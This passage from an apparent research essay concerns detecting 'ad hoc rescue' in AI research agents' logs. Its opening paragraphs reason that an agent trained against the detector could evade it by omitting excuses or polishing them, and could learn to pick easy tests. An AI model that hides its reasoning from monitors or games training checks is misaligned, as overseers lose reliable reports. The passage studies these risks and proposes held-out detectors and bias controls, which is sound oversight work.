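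Applying this to ad hoc rescue is an inference, because Google's penalty concerned shortcuts and no published experiment appears to have trained a research agent against a rescue detector. But such an agent would have a similar opportunity to evade detection. It could avoid flags by giving up unsupported hypotheses, which is what the developer wants, but it could also keep them and either omit the excuses or learn to write ones that sound better supported. If it omitted the excuses, the chemistry log would still contain the wrong hydrogen count and the wrong answer, but a detector that searched for patches would find none, because "So this isn't isopropyl ester" and the remark about simulation errors would be gone.

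The following precautions are also inferences. A developer could reward agents for running a test that their patch might fail, since the log records the test whatever the agent writes about it. Agents might then learn to choose easy tests, so the developer should keep a second detector that never influences training and check whether its results start to differ from the first detector's. Planting contradictory results would also help, because the overseer would know about them even if the agent didn't mention them.

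Shi and colleagues say the next stress test for their system is to train against its scores. The system makes a median of 652 model calls per run, so they consider it suited to after-the-fact evaluation but not to use as a training reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether penalizing flagged patches makes rescues rarer or only harder to detect.

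### When the overseer is biased

People can also use "ad hoc" to dismiss a defence of something they don't believe. An overseer who dislikes a hypothesis may demand a test of every excuse made for it but accept similar excuses for a hypothesis they favour. The risk is greatest at the last question of the decision procedure, whether background knowledge supports the patch, because coders draw on their own beliefs to answer it. It is much easier to settle whether the agent ran a test. Coders should therefore record which question decided each verdict, so that a second expert can recheck the verdicts that rest on judgement.

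Mirror cases can measure this bias. The invented agent claims that removing duplicates helps, gets a worse loss after removing them, and blames the learning rate. The overseer writes a second log, swapping the two losses and having the agent claim that keeping duplicates helps. The excuse and its support are the same in both logs. If coders who believe removing duplicates helps call the excuse ad hoc 40% of the time in the first log and 60% in the second, the difference comes from their opinion of the claim. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 100 independent codings of each version.

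Knowing whether a hypothesis turned out to be true causes a related error. Le Verrier's proposal of the planet Vulcan, for example, looks more desperate now than it did in 1859. When Kirgis and colleagues asked models to judge the airline tasks, they supplied the official answer but withheld whether the agent's submission had passed. That suits a search for faulty tasks, but for coding rescues the official answer should stay hidden too, because a coder who knows that the hypothesis is false will find it harder to credit a reasonable defence. Coders can see the answer after recording their verdicts, and the overseer can count how many then want to change them.

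Blind coding does not help if the overseer chooses the logs with an outcome in mind. An overseer who runs the detector only on logs with unwelcome conclusions will find rescues only in those logs, and based on the earlier figures, about half the flags will be false. The overseer should run the detector on every log, or on a random sample drawn before anyone has read the conclusions.
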